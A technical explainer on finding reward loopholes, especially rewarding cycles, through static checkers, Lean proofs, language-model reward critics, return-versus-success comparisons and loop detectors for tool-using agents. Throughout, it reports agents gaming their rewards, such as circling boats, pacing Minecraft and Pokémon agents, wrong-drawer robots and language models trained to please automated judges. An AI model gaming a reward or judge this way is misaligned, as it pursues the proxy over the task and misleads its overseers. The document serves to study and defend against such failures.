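As of release 1.2.1, audieleon counts 44 rules. Nineteen concern the reward, 13 the training settings and 4 the design of the neural network. The remaining 8 are advisory notes about problems that the tool can't detect. Two of the reward rules deal directly with loops. One checks for rewards that reappear after the agent collects them, and the other checks for shaping rewards that the agent can earn by moving in a cycle.

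The main example is Coast Runners, the boat game in which an agent circled to collect rewards instead of finishing the race. Without running the game, *goodhart* calculates that the loop is worth 800 and the goal 100, and it reports a critical fault. The calculation depends on whether the targets come back and how many of them the boat can hit before time runs out. Neither fact is in the reward for hitting a target, so somebody who knew the game must have supplied them.

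For the three rooms, the same comparison is between the 10 that the robot can earn at B in 30 steps and the 5 at G. The 10 depends on a lap taking three steps, which comes from the map. A checker therefore can't make the comparison if the designer declares only "1 for entering B", and it will pass the reward function if the designer wrongly declares that the reward can't recur.

A second example shows how leaving a fact about the environment out of the description can cause a false alarm. The user enters only a goal reward of 1, a penalty of 0.01 per step, and a limit of 500 steps. The tool reports a critical fault, that dying beats surviving by a factor of 9.6. The concern is reasonable, because an agent that never finds the goal loses 5 over the whole episode and would do better to end it early. But the input doesn't specify whether the agent can die, and in a maze with no hazards the warning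 would be wrong.

audieleon provides ways to deal with unwanted warnings. A user can switch off a particular rule or mark a reward as intentional, and either choice adds information about the task that the numbers lack. A team can also run the tool automatically on every change to a project, so that a critical warning blocks the change.

### What the proofs cover

Twenty-four of the rules are linked to theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. audieleon reports 103 theorems with no gaps, including Ng and colleagues' theorem on potential-based shaping and Skalse and colleagues' results on hackability. Writing the hackability results in Lean also exposed an edge case. With only two policies, two rewards that rank them differently are unhackable only if one of the rewards gives both policies the same return.

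The links between rules and theorems have three strengths:

- Thirteen rules are "verified", which means that the check in the tool is a direct instance of the theorem.
- Seven are "grounded". The theorem proves the central idea, and the tool adds discounting and numerical thresholds that the theorem doesn't cover.
- Four are "motivated". The theorem shows why a problem matters, and the tool looks for signs of it with a rule of thumb.

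A "motivated" rule can therefore be wrong even though its theorem is true. Even for a "verified" rule, Lean checks the theorem but not the tool, which is a Python program. The author claims that the program does what the theorem describes.

Translating code for a prover can introduce errors. When Siboni and colleagues first audited steel-rolling controllers with Z3, they checked whether each controller's reductions change consistently with the thickness of the slab. Their translator kept out-of-date values for code it couldn't handle, so Z3 checked a constant reduction instead and "proved" the property for 63 controllers, including the best one, which violates it. After the translator was repaired, Z3 could no longer prove the property for any of the 174 controllers.

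### When the list and the function differ

The larger gap lies between the declared list and the function that pays the agent. Suppose the exit designer declares a penalty of 0.1 per step, a reward of 5 at G, and a reward of 1 for the first entry into B. The designer then forgets the flag and trains the robot with the first version of the code. With a limit of 30 steps, the two compare as follows:

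| | Declared list | Function in use |
|---|---|---|
| Most payments for entering B | 1 | 10 |
| Best total reward | 5.7 | 12.0 |
| Best plan | Leave at once | Nine laps, then leave |

A proof that the declared rewards contain no rewarding cycle would be correct but irrelevant to this robot, because the function rewards something that isn't declared. A stronger theorem wouldn't help, because every theorem here covers only the declared rewards.

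*goodhart* narrows the gap for Python code by letting the designer put the list directly above the function and use the same named constants in both. If somebody changes the bonus for staying alive from 1 to 2, the list changes too. audieleon describes this as preventing "drift" between the two. It works for the numbers, but not if somebody changes the conditions under which the function applies them or adds a new term only to the function. Either change leaves the list, and any verdict derived from it, the same.

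One remedy is to have a program generate the reward function from the list instead of writing it separately. Another is to compute the reward both ways on recorded steps and look for differences. This test has to use whole episodes, because the missing flag changes the reward only on the second visit to B. If each step is tested alone with fresh flags, the list and the function both give 1 for entering B.

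The tool can't catch some faults even when the list matches the function exactly. audieleon's own examples include robots that exploit errors in a physics simulator, agents that game a reward learned from people's judgements, and requirements that the tool can't check because nobody turned them into a reward.

It is also unclear how accurately the tool detects the faults it is meant to catch. *Reward Failure Dataset*, by audieleon, contains 213 reward functions, each traced to a published paper, of which 135 have documented failures and 78 are well designed. It also includes *goodhart*'s result for each function, so it is a useful starting point for a test. The test would not be independent, though, because audieleon built both the dataset and the tool, and 66 of the entries are the tool's built-in examples. Any precision score on the dataset should be compared with the 63 per cent that a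 program would get by flagging every entry.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read the code, the list and a description of the task together. It can also use clues that a formal analysis ignores, such as the function name `patrol_reward`, but its conclusions are not guaranteed to be correct.

In an early example, *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for Minecraft, where agents rarely find what they are looking for without intermediate rewards. GPT-4 then reviewed the code in a separate role, the Reward Critic. The Critic received the task description, facts about the game, the available inputs and the rules for writing rewards. It checked whether the code followed those rules and matched the comments explaining the plan behind it. If the Critic found a fault, GPT-4 revised the code, for up to three rounds of review.

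Adding the Critic raised the agents' success at finding diamond ore from 35.1 to 40.5 per cent. As an example of an error it can catch, Li and colleagues describe code that penalises "magma" when the game's word is "lava", so the penalty never applies. A syntax check alone would accept either word. The percentages measure the agents' success, not the share of faults the Critic found.

The Critic missed a loop. The reward function encouraged the agent to keep moving, and the agent learned to collect the reward by moving back and forth. A third component, which read records of failed runs, found the problem only after training. The fix was to encourage the agent to visit new places. If each place is rewarded only once, this is the one-time guard with a flag for every place.

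Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement*, tested a reward critic by planting an error in the reward code for simulated mobile agents, which had to collect data without colliding. They changed a minus sign to a plus in the collision penalty, so the agents earned reward for colliding. A sign error like this can easily create a rewarding cycle, since an agent can collide, back away and collide again.

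The critic, which used GPT-4o, found the error and corrected it. A comparison system modelled on Eureka, in which a language model revises the whole reward function at once, only adjusted the reward weights, even when told in the prompt that the code contained errors.

This single fault isn't enough to estimate an error rate. Xie and colleagues also gave the critic more than the code. It received one part of the reward at a time, along with the requirement that part was meant to satisfy, and a separate component reported whether training had met that requirement. A reversed sign is much easier to find given that collisions should be zero and the agents are still colliding.

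Both studies used models that are now old. The comparison by Hou and colleagues is again the best source for a more recent measurement of how well models find loops by reading code. A coding agent running on GPT-5.5 found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures and raised 140 alerts. The same model found 23 and raised 183 alerts when it read one file at a time. Many of these loops run through several files, which probably explains part of the difference.

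The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, though. The 68 failures are those IAL-Scan had found, so it scores 100 per cent by construction. The coding agent had three minutes per project and hit a time or error limit in 75 of the 264 projects. The other system read at most 80 files per project and at most 3,000 characters of each.

A model reviewer's verdicts can also change between runs. When Hou and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same 340 candidates three times, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the real failures. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept only 41, despite passing nearly twice as many alerts. A designer who asks a model to review reward code should therefore ask more than once and shouldn't treat an approval as a guarantee.

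### Scanning for forbidden patterns

Language models now write far more reward functions than people could review by hand. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) produced 32,112 tasks for training agents to use a computer, each with its own reward function. A program-writing agent sets up two virtual computers, one in the starting state and one with the task completed. A second agent writes the reward function without seeing the first agent's scripts. The function must return 0 for the starting state and 1 for the completed one.

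Before accepting a function, their system scans its text for six forbidden patterns:

- setting a "verified" flag to true without computing anything;
- giving a flag a placeholder value and then awarding points for it;
- returning a fixed score for success without inspecting the computer;
- awarding points merely because a file exists;
- calling an external program, whose results may be easy to fake;
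- awarding points after a comment which claims that a check took place, when no code performs it.

The last pattern is a reason for caution when models review code, because they treat comments as evidence of what the code does. The scan uses text matching and syntax tree analysis, and any function that matches goes back to its author.

A scan like this takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it checks how the code is written rather than what it does. A function that awards points for any file longer than zero bytes does check a property of the file, so it could get past the ban on rewarding mere existence even though it is hardly any stricter than the functions the ban is meant to catch. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scan reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

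None of the six patterns concerns loops, and these reward functions have little need for one that does. Each computes a single score between 0 and 1 from the final state of the computer, so an agent can't collect it twice. A one-time flag would have the same effect, but here the guarantee comes from how the system calls the function, which the function's code doesn't show. If the same code were used to reward the agent after every action, the agent could complete the task and then collect the full reward on each remaining step.

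After the scan, several language models from different families voted on whether to keep each task, considering among other things the risk that an agent could cheat. They rejected about 3,100. Wang and colleagues then had a capable agent attempt the remaining tasks and removed another 1,278 that it either couldn't solve or solved trivially. The reward code for those 1,278 tasks had passed every earlier check.

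## Comparing return with task success in rollouts

Static checks don't show what a trained agent will do. A designer can record the agent's runs, or rollouts, and compare the return with a success signal, a separate measurement of whether the agent did the task. If the reward is sound, the agent should succeed more often as it learns to collect more reward, so a rise in return without a rise in success may mean that it has found an exploit. The comparison needs neither a model nor the reward code, so it also works on physical robots and on rewards that come from a neural network.

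### The procedure

1. Choose the success signal before training starts.
2. Train the agent, saving its policy at regular intervals.
3. Run each saved policy many times under the same conditions. Record the return, each term of the reward, and the success signal.
4. Flag any stretch of training in which the average return rises while success stalls or falls.

The comparison needs both the return and the task success rate, and published work often omits one. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* looked closely at eight driving papers whose rewards included shaping, and only three of them reported the return. In the other five, a reader can't easily tell whether a car crashed often because it had learned badly or because the reward encouraged crashing.

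### The same 300 steps, judged by two designers

Suppose the three-room robot has a limit of 300 steps and each step takes 12 seconds, so a full run lasts an hour. A robot that laps for the whole hour earns 100 × 0.7 = 70, and one that leaves at once earns 5.7. The table also includes two intermediate policies, under which the robot leaves with a fixed probability each time it is in room C.

| Chance of leaving from C | Average return | Runs that reach G | Rooms entered in the hour |
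|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.7 | 100% | 2 |
| 10% | 12.0 | 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 47.5 | 63% | 190 |
| 0% | 70.0 | 0% | 300 |

As training increases the return, the robot's behaviour moves down the rows of the table. The exit designer defines success as reaching G. The rate of success falls from 100 per cent to zero while the return grows twelvefold, so the check shows divergence. The patrol designer defines success as rooms entered per hour, which rises with the return in every row, so the check shows agreement. Both results are correct because each designer has specified the task by supplying a success signal.

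Between the first two rows, the return doubles while success stays at 100 per cent. An agent learning to waste fewer steps would produce the same pattern, because its return would rise while its success rate was already at the maximum. Recording the time taken would distinguish the two cases, since the robot in the second row needs 30 steps on average to get out instead of 3.

As with the 30-step limit, the best plan is to lap for as long as possible and leave on the last step. Here that plan completes 99 laps and earns a return of 75.0. The exit designer's check would miss the lapping unless its signal were stricter, such as "reached G within ten steps".

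### Where automated systems get their success signal

Systems that use language models to write reward functions also have to judge those functions, and most rely on people for this. Eureka generates batches of reward functions, ranks them with a fitness function, and refines the best. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) point out in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* that the fitness function depends on user-defined metrics, which they had to supply themselves when they ran Eureka for comparison. For a simulated four-legged "ant" they used average forward speed, and for a robot arm opening a cabinet they counted the steps on which the drawer was open far enough. A cycle search would flag the ant's repeated stride, but average forward speed counts that stride as success, so the ant's designer has already ruled out this false positive.

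*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CARD, which uses a success flag for each run. After training, CARD gives the language model the success rate, the average return and the total from each reward term. The model then revises the reward code.

CARD also uses the flags to test a revised reward without training again. It recalculates the reward for old runs and checks whether the successful ones score higher than the failed ones. Sun and colleagues compare the average reward per step instead of the total, because episodes usually end on success, so a failed run can collect more total reward by lasting longer.

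That correction would hide the exit designer's problem. Leaving at once earns 1.9 per step, while lapping for 300 steps earns about 0.23 and completing 99 laps before exiting earns 0.25. Every successful run therefore scores higher per step than every failed one, so the reward passes the check, even though an agent that maximises its total reward would lap for an hour instead of leaving at once. The fault would then show up as a low success rate when CARD trained an agent with the reward.

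Cardenoso and Caarls tried to remove the hand-written metrics. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a description of the robot and a sentence such as "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible". A language model proposes a way to measure success and writes the code for it. The system does this three times and picks the best reward function by a vote among the three programs' results. The best result from ten attempts was comparable to or better than Eureka's on most of the five tasks. With either system, the average attempt was worse than the simulator's default reward on every task.

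The sentence is still a task specification, though it takes little effort to write. Having one language model write both the reward and the measure of success is also risky. If the model misreads the sentence the same way both times, return and success will rise together while the agent does the wrong thing. Cardenoso and Caarls guarded against this in their evaluation by judging the final results with the hand-written metrics.

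### How often the comparison is right

Shihab and colleagues ran the largest test on reinforcement learning. They trained agents with five algorithms in 15 environments, and three experts judged that the agent was gaming its reward in 21.3 per cent of the labelled episodes. The detectors found 81.7 per cent of these cases, with a precision of 78.4 per cent.

Two of the six detectors compare the reward with the true objective. One learns the usual ratio between the two from normal episodes and flags any episode whose ratio is too far from it. The other tracks their correlation over 50 steps at a time and flags a large drop. The remaining four check for odd reward patterns, unusual sequences of actions, extreme scores, and interference with the reward code.

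The two comparisons contributed the most. Removing either one lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.80 to 0.76, while removing any of the other four lowered it by at most 0.013. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a well-defined true objective, which limits its use where people disagree about the goal.

A revised version appeared the following year under a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026). It added a second kind of test, which changes something that shouldn't matter and measures how far the score falls. For example, if an agent's high reward disappears when the simulator's physics changes slightly, the agent was probably exploiting a bug.

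For reinforcement learning, the revision reports the same precision and recall for this method, on the same number of episodes, as the earlier version, which had no stress tests. The details in its appendix also describe the original six detectors. The numbers are therefore evidence for those detectors, not for how well stress tests work on reinforcement-learning agents.

The stress tests have their own results for language models. Akter and colleagues trained models to please an automated judge and had people label 1,200 responses. They measured how much the judge's score changed when they altered only a response's format, such as its bullet points, and when they altered its content. A score that depended mainly on format counted as a sign of gaming. Combined with two other detectors, this test had a precision of 74.2 per cent and a recall of 78.6 per cent according to the abstract, but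 71.7 and 75.2 per cent according to the tables for the full system.

One of those other detectors also compares return with success, by tracking how well the judge's scores correlate with human scores. For models trained to summarise text with GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the detector raised an alarm at the fourth.

The stress test alone found only 12 to 18 per cent of faults that don't depend on format, such as confidently stating falsehoods or inventing citations, while tracking the correlation found 67 to 71 per cent. This is the most relevant result for rewarding cycles, which are likely to be stable faults of the same sort. If the reward at B changes from 1 to 0.9, a lap still earns 0.6 and the robot still laps, so a small disturbance doesn't expose the cycle.

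Akter and colleagues also examined 50 false alarms and 50 missed cases from the reinforcement-learning data. In 42 per cent of the false alarms, the agent was trying a new but legitimate strategy. One simulated runner set off an alarm by moving backwards early in training, which later led to a 12 per cent gain in energy efficiency. In another 18 per cent, the agent was bad at the task, so its reward and the true objective were poorly correlated. In 38 per cent of the missed cases, the gap between reward and objective was too small to cross the threshold, and 22 per cent developed too slowly for the detectors to pick up.

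Neither version reports accuracy for cycles separately. Their largest category, "specification gaming", includes boats going in circles but also other ways of satisfying the letter of a reward. Akter and colleagues ran the detectors on recreated runs of the Coast Runners boat, and the ratio detector flagged the circling with a confidence of 0.89, but one famous case can't provide an error rate.

### When success and the fault rise together

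A success signal can also rise while the agent learns something unwanted. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the robot against a written instruction. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points on average, but the rate at which the robot failed by opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points.

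Return and success both went up, so the basic comparison would not have revealed a problem. When Luo and colleagues instead rewarded the robot using the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open, success rose by 13.9 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, within the margin of error.

Most of the untrained robot's failures achieved little and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress, so it scored 0.61 on average, close to the 0.64 for a success and far above the overall average of 0.32. Training replaced the low-scoring failures with successes and wrong-drawer runs.

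Luo and colleagues make this precise for training that penalises the agent for moving away from its initial policy. Let β be the strength of the penalty, r the reward for a run, and p(c) the share of runs with outcome c. When the penalty is strong, the rate at which log p(c) grows as 1/β increases is

E[r | c] − E[r],

where both averages are over the initial policy's runs. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above average, even if success scores higher.

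This gives a check that a designer can do before training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation set.
2. Label each run as a success, the particular failure of concern, or another failure.
3. Score every run with the proposed reward.
4. Flag the reward if that failure scores higher on average than the runs it could replace.

On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer run could replace any other run. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube that had a decoy beside it, and it chose which cube to stack by position. Stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the red cube, so Luo and colleagues compared only those two outcomes.

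The check takes one labelled pass of 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 runs for a single training session. A simulator can label the runs, or a person can label them from video. Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies and made seven of the predictions before training. All nine predictions were correct. In the five studies where the check flagged the reward, training on that reward produced 5 to 69 percentage points more wrong-object failures than training on the simulator's record. In the other four, there was no difference.

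Nine out of nine is a good record, but the studies covered only two tasks, and all but one used Robometer or a variant of it. They also concern robots that act on the wrong object, so they provide no direct evidence about cycles.

The same calculation does work on the three rooms. Suppose an untrained robot picks one of the two doors in C at random. Its average return is 6.4. About 3 per cent of its runs contain five or more laps, and these runs have an average return of 9.9. In 512 runs, the exit designer could expect to see 16 of these long runs, label them as failures, and predict before any training that they will become more common. The patrol designer would get the same numbers but would label the long runs as successes. If the reward at B were 0.2, so that each lap reduced the return by 0.1, the long runs would score below average and the check would not flag them.

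### What rollouts show without a success signal

Recorded rollouts are still useful when nobody has defined success. If the log lists each reward term separately, a program can count how often the agent receives each one. A designer who expected one reward for entering B will notice a hundred in 300 steps.

A program can also find the cycle itself. It keeps a running total of the reward and stores the lowest total the agent has had in each state. If the agent returns to a state with a higher total than the stored one, it has completed a rewarding cycle. The lapping robot starts in A with a total of 0 and returns to A three steps later with 0.7. If the log records the full state and actions always have the same result, this proves that a rewarding cycle exists, even without a written model. If chance affects the results, a single lap that gains reward may have been luck.

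Changing the step limit gives another sign. With limits of 30, 300 and 3,000 steps, a robot that only laps earns 7, 70 and 700, and it visits the same three rooms each time. Each extra step adds about 0.23, which is the cycle mean. A robot that leaves at once earns 5.7 under every limit. Return can also grow with the limit when an agent explores a large area and collects rewards along the way, but that agent keeps reaching new states. (Where the state includes exact positions and speeds, almost every state is new, so a program needs a rule for which ones to treat as the same.)

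The patrol designer's recordings would show all of these signs too, so the signs establish looping and not necessarily a fault.

### How much a clean set of rollouts rules out

If an agent loops in a fraction p of its runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 300, this chance is 5 per cent when p is 0.99 per cent. A designer who sees no looping in 300 runs can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 runs.

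The calculation assumes that the designer would recognise every case. If a detector finds only 81.7 per cent of them, as in tests by Shihab and colleagues, 300 clean runs give a bound of about 1.2 per cent.

The bound also applies only to the policy that produced the runs, under the starting conditions used. The untrained robot, which picks its door at random, has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing ten or more laps in a run, so there is a 75 per cent chance that this never happens in 300 runs. But training on the same reward at γ = 0.99 can produce a robot that laps in every run.

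Testing a claim about what training will produce requires separate training sessions, which take far more compute than rollouts. Cardenoso and Caarls trained five agents with each final reward function, which is more than many designers could train. If none of five independently trained agents loops, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share of training sessions that end in looping is still 45 per cent, and running each agent thousands of times would not lower it.

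### Loopholes that tuning leaves behind

Rollouts can also appear free of problems because the designer adjusted the reward until they did. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* found that this is common. All eight research groups that explained how they designed their rewards had tested an agent, adjusted the reward, and repeated the process until the agent drove acceptably.

The survey found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. It suggests trial and error as a likely reason, because a designer would notice a car going in circles and change the reward. Subtle loopholes are harder to see in an agent's behaviour. The adjusted reward may also suit only the learning algorithm and training length used during the tests, and the survey suggests that designers usually train the final agent for longer. A reward repaired this way may therefore pass a later inspection of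 its rollouts and still contain a loophole.

This can happen in the three rooms. Suppose the exit designer sees the robot lapping at γ = 0.99 and lowers the payment at B until the lapping stops. With a payment of 0.35, leaving at once is worth 4.95 and lapping forever is worth 1.78, so a well-trained robot leaves every time. Return and success now agree. But a lap still earns 0.05, and if somebody later raises γ to 0.999, lapping forever is worth 16.8 and leaving at once is worth only 5.0.

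The survey recommends a more careful comparison for suspicious behaviour. The designer changes a recorded run as little as possible to remove the behaviour, then compares the returns of the two versions. If the worse run earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. Under the adjusted reward, a run with one lap before the exit earns 5.10 without discounting, and the same run without the lap earns 5.05. The designer has to suspect the lap before trying this, but the robot no longer makes one after the adjustment, although a cycle search on the model would still find it.

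## Checking systems whose states never exactly repeat

A cycle search on a model can find a loop that no agent follows yet, but only if the model has a path back to an earlier state, which many realistic models lack.

States may never exactly repeat when they include continuous positions and speeds, since a robot that returns to a room will stop a few millimetres from where it stood before. States also never repeat if they include a clock or a counter that only rises, such as a vehicle's mileage. A recorded history has the same effect. For example, an agent built on a language model chooses each action from a record of the task so far, which gets longer with every step.

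Designers have good reasons to include these things. If the three-room robot has a limit of 30 steps, whether it should leave from C depends on how many steps remain, so it needs a clock in its state to decide.

### Adding a step counter to the three rooms

Suppose each state consists of a room and the number of steps taken so far. The robot starts in (A, 0), moves to (B, 1) and (C, 2), and then reaches either (A, 3) or (G, 3). With a limit of 30 steps, it can reach 41 states, 31 inside the rooms and 10 at the exit. Every move increases the step count, so the graph has no cycles, and a search for rewarding cycles finds none, whatever the rewards are. The robot still gets its highest total reward, 12.0, by completing nine laps and then leaving on the last step.

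The certificate is true, but it doesn't help the exit designer. It shows that no run's total can exceed that of the best run that never repeats a state. Here no run repeats a state, so the best such run is the one with nine laps. Without a step limit, the model has infinitely many states, and the total can grow without bound even though the graph has no cycles.

### Merging states into groups

The obvious remedy is to ignore the clock and treat all the states in one room as a single state. The same idea works for positions, speeds and mileage, provided that the checker follows certain rules:

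1. Divide the states into a finite number of groups.
2. Draw an arrow from one group to another whenever any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. If a state can lead to another in its own group, draw an arrow from the group to itself.
3. Label each arrow with the largest reward of any real transition that it represents.
4. Search the graph of groups for rewarding cycles.

If the search finds no rewarding cycles, the return of every real run is limited. Each step of a run corresponds to an arrow between groups whose reward is at least as large as the real one, so the path through the groups earns at least as much as the run. Because the graph has no rewarding cycles, cutting out repeated visits can't lower the path's total. With K groups, at most K − 1 arrows remain, so the run earned at most K − 1 times the largest reward on any arrow, or 0 if all the rewards are negative.

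This proof doesn't need any state to recur. It also covers random transitions, as long as every possible outcome has an arrow.

Merging states by room turns the model with a clock back into the original graph, and the search again finds the lap that gains 0.7. If the payment at B is 0.2, the lap loses 0.1 and the search finds no profitable lap. The four groups then give an upper limit of 4.9 on the total reward of any run starting at A, however long the clock runs.

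The proof fails if the checker breaks either rule about arrows. If it draws arrows only for transitions in recorded runs, it may leave out the door from C to A. If it uses average rewards instead of the largest, it may miss a loop with a positive total reward. Suppose that entering B through the left half of the doorway gives a reward of 0.5 and entering through the right half gives 0.1. The average of 0.3 cancels the three step penalties, so the lap sums to zero and passes, but a robot that always enters through the left half gains 0.2 per lap.

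A rewarding cycle among groups, however, may not exist in the real system. The one-time reward at B produces such a false cycle if the checker merges "A, unrewarded" with "A, rewarded". The checker can test a reported cycle by trying to follow it in the real system. If the attempt fails, the checker can split the groups where it failed, and one split is enough in this example.

Sometimes splitting cells cannot remove a false cycle. The robot rewarded for reducing its distance to a fixed target three metres away can never earn more than 3 in total. If it moves along a straight line divided into one-centimetre cells, it earns up to 0.01 by moving towards the target within one cell, and the graph of cells represents this move as a loop that can repeat forever. Smaller cells reduce the reward for each loop, but the loop remains.

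The cells still limit the total reward. Changes in cell account for at most 3 over a whole run, and each step can add at most 0.01 to that, so a run of 1,000 steps earns at most 3 + 10 = 13. Interval analysis of the same reward gave a limit of 100.

### Matching near repeats in recorded runs

A checker with rollouts but no model can look for steps that nearly repeat earlier ones. It needs a rule for how close two steps must be to count as a repeat, and two systems from 2026 use very different rules.

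*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that call software tools. It counts a step as a loop if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets a byte-for-byte identical result. Differences in spacing or in the order of the arguments don't matter. The rule ignores the rest of the agent's history, which never recurs.

In one run, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had never marked that server as visited. The rule counts the second and third searches as loops. If marking other servers had changed the result, the repeated search would have been useful, and the rule would not have counted it as a loop.

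DeLoop, the paper's training method, uses these steps as bad examples. It pairs each one with the first later action in the same run that differs from it and isn't itself a loop, and trains the agent to prefer the later action. This needs no reward or success signal. On CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tool-use tasks, the share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent for the model Qwen3-8B. The average number of steps fell from 15.0 to 4.7, while task success hardly changed, from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent. Task success rose more for the larger Qwen3-32B, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

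Reducing loops didn't always increase success. With a version of the method trained on additional environments, the share of AppWorld runs with loops fell from 73.7 to 40.9 per cent, but success also fell, from 7.0 to 5.8 per cent. In ScienceWorld, success fell from 3.5 to 1.5 per cent.

Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, trained agents on the opening of the video game Pokémon Red. Their early agents paced between two tiles to collect small rewards for movement. They added penalties for three kinds of repetition:

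- visiting the same tile more than three times, with a larger penalty after five visits;
- repeating a pattern within the last 20 actions;
- returning again and again to within a small radius of an earlier position.

The share of episodes with loops fell from 41.2 to 4.7 per cent. Mudireddy and Patibandla counted an episode as looping if the agent visited one tile more than ten times or triggered the pattern detector more than 20 times. The anti-loop penalties target the same behaviour, so the fall mainly shows that the agent learned to avoid the penalties. The trained agents left the house in about 65 per cent of episodes and won the first battle in about half, but Mudireddy and Patibandla did not compare task success with and without the penalties.

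Both rules would flag the patrol designer's robot. It enters B ten times in 30 steps, and on a quiet night it finds the same thing there every time.

### Choosing a threshold

A strict rule for detecting repetition misses exploits. Chen and colleagues mention OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, which reports an agent as stuck only when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. That rule would have missed the three server searches. DeLoop's rule would also miss a repeated call whose result includes the current time, because the result would differ each time.

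A loose rule produces false positives. Chen and colleagues compared runs of six models and found that, on average, 59.5 per cent of runs with a loop failed, against 33.4 per cent of runs without one. A loop is therefore a warning sign, but about 40 per cent of the flagged runs succeeded. PokeRL counts visits regardless of what they achieve, so it also penalises an agent that crosses the same tile a fourth time on its way somewhere new. Mudireddy and Patibandla found that large penalties for repetition made training collapse, and they settled on values between 0.02 and 0.2.

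When positions are continuous, the chance of finding a match depends on the threshold. Suppose the three-room robot enters B through a doorway one metre wide and crosses it at a random point each time. In ten laps, the chance that any two crossings lie within a millimetre of each other is only 9 per cent. At one centimetre the chance is 61 per cent, and at ten centimetres a match is almost certain. But if the robot moves half a metre per step, any threshold above half a metre matches each position with the one before it, so the check would report a rewarding loop even for a robot that collects the reward at B once and walks straight out.

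The right tolerance is also harder to find when the state includes more than position. Suppose the checker also compares speed and heading, both as random as position, and allows each a tolerance of a tenth of its range. Two crossings then match on all three only 0.7 per cent of the time. Ten laps contain 45 pairs of crossings, so about 0.3 matches are expected, compared with 8.6 for position alone.

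A near repeat proves there is a rewarding cycle if the robot can return to the exact earlier state and keep some of the reward it gained. Suppose the robot gains reward between two nearby states, and can always return from the later state to the earlier one while losing at most c. If the gain is larger than c, returning completes a rewarding cycle. For example, a robot that ends a lap five centimetres from its starting point has gained 0.7. If one extra step takes it back exactly and leaves it with 0.6, the cycle is rewarding. A robot that has moved five centimetres towards its target under the distance reward has gained 0.05, but it loses all of that by moving back.

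Control theorists make a similar assumption. *The Cesàro Value Iteration* (Mair, Schwenkel and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the controller can steer in a fixed number of steps between any two states close to the best loop. A language-model agent with a complete record of its actions can't do this, because no later action shortens the record.

### Storage functions

Near-repeat checks cover only recorded runs. A storage function covers every run the system allows. It is a bounded function V of the state such that, for every possible transition from s to s′ with reward r,

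r ≤ V(s) − V(s′).

A step can earn reward only if V falls by at least as much. If a step raises V, the agent must pay at least that amount. Adding up the inequality over a run from s₀ to s_T gives

total reward ≤ [V(s₀) − V(s₁)] + [V(s₁) − V(s₂)] + … = V(s₀) − V(s_T),

because the values in between cancel. The total can therefore never exceed V(s₀) minus the lowest value of V.

The distance reward is the simplest continuous example. If V is the distance to the target, the reward on each step equals V(s) − V(s′). The robot starts at V = 3 and V is never negative, so it can earn at most 3, which is the true limit. Dividing the space into cells couldn't give this bound because it amounts to using a V that is constant within each cell, which can't account for reward earned inside a cell.

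No storage function exists for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. Every lap earns reward, so the total eventually exceeds any limit implied by a bounded V. This holds even if no lap ends in exactly the state where it began.

In a finite deterministic graph, a storage function exists exactly when there is no rewarding cycle. If a storage function exists, the right-hand sides of its inequalities add up to zero around any cycle, so no cycle can be rewarding. The same argument made the final Bellman-Ford costs a proof.

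For the other direction, suppose there is no rewarding cycle, and let V(s) be the largest total reward on any path from s, counting a path of no steps as 0. V(s) is finite, again because cutting out cycles never lowers a total. Mair and colleagues also use this step in a related proof. V also satisfies the inequality V(s) ≥ r + V(s′), because the agent can step from s to s′ and then follow the best path from there. Control engineers call V the available storage.

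With a reward of 0.2 at B, the available storage is 4.9 in A, 4.8 in B, 4.9 in C and 0 in G. These values are the final Bellman-Ford distances plus 4.9. The same values work in the model with a clock, because V need not depend on the step counter.

V must be bounded. With the original reward of 1 and no step limit, a function that falls by at least 0.9 with every tick of the clock can satisfy the inequality, but it falls forever and so puts no bound on the return. With a step limit, a bounded V does exist, but the bound it gives on the return grows with the number of permitted steps, as a lapping robot's return does.

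### Limiting the average reward

A small change to the inequality turns this growth into something the checker can measure. Allow a fixed amount ρ on every step:

r ≤ ρ + V(s) − V(s′).

After T steps, the total reward is at most ρT + V(s₀) − V(s_T). Dividing by T gives an average of at most ρ plus a term that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, so the long-run average reward is at most ρ.

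For the original three rooms, ρ = 0.7/3 works, with V = 0 in A, −2/3 in B, −1/3 in C and −5 in G:

| Move | Reward | ρ + V(s) − V(s′) |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 | 0.233 + 0.667 = 0.9 |
| B to C | −0.1 | 0.233 − 0.333 = −0.1 |
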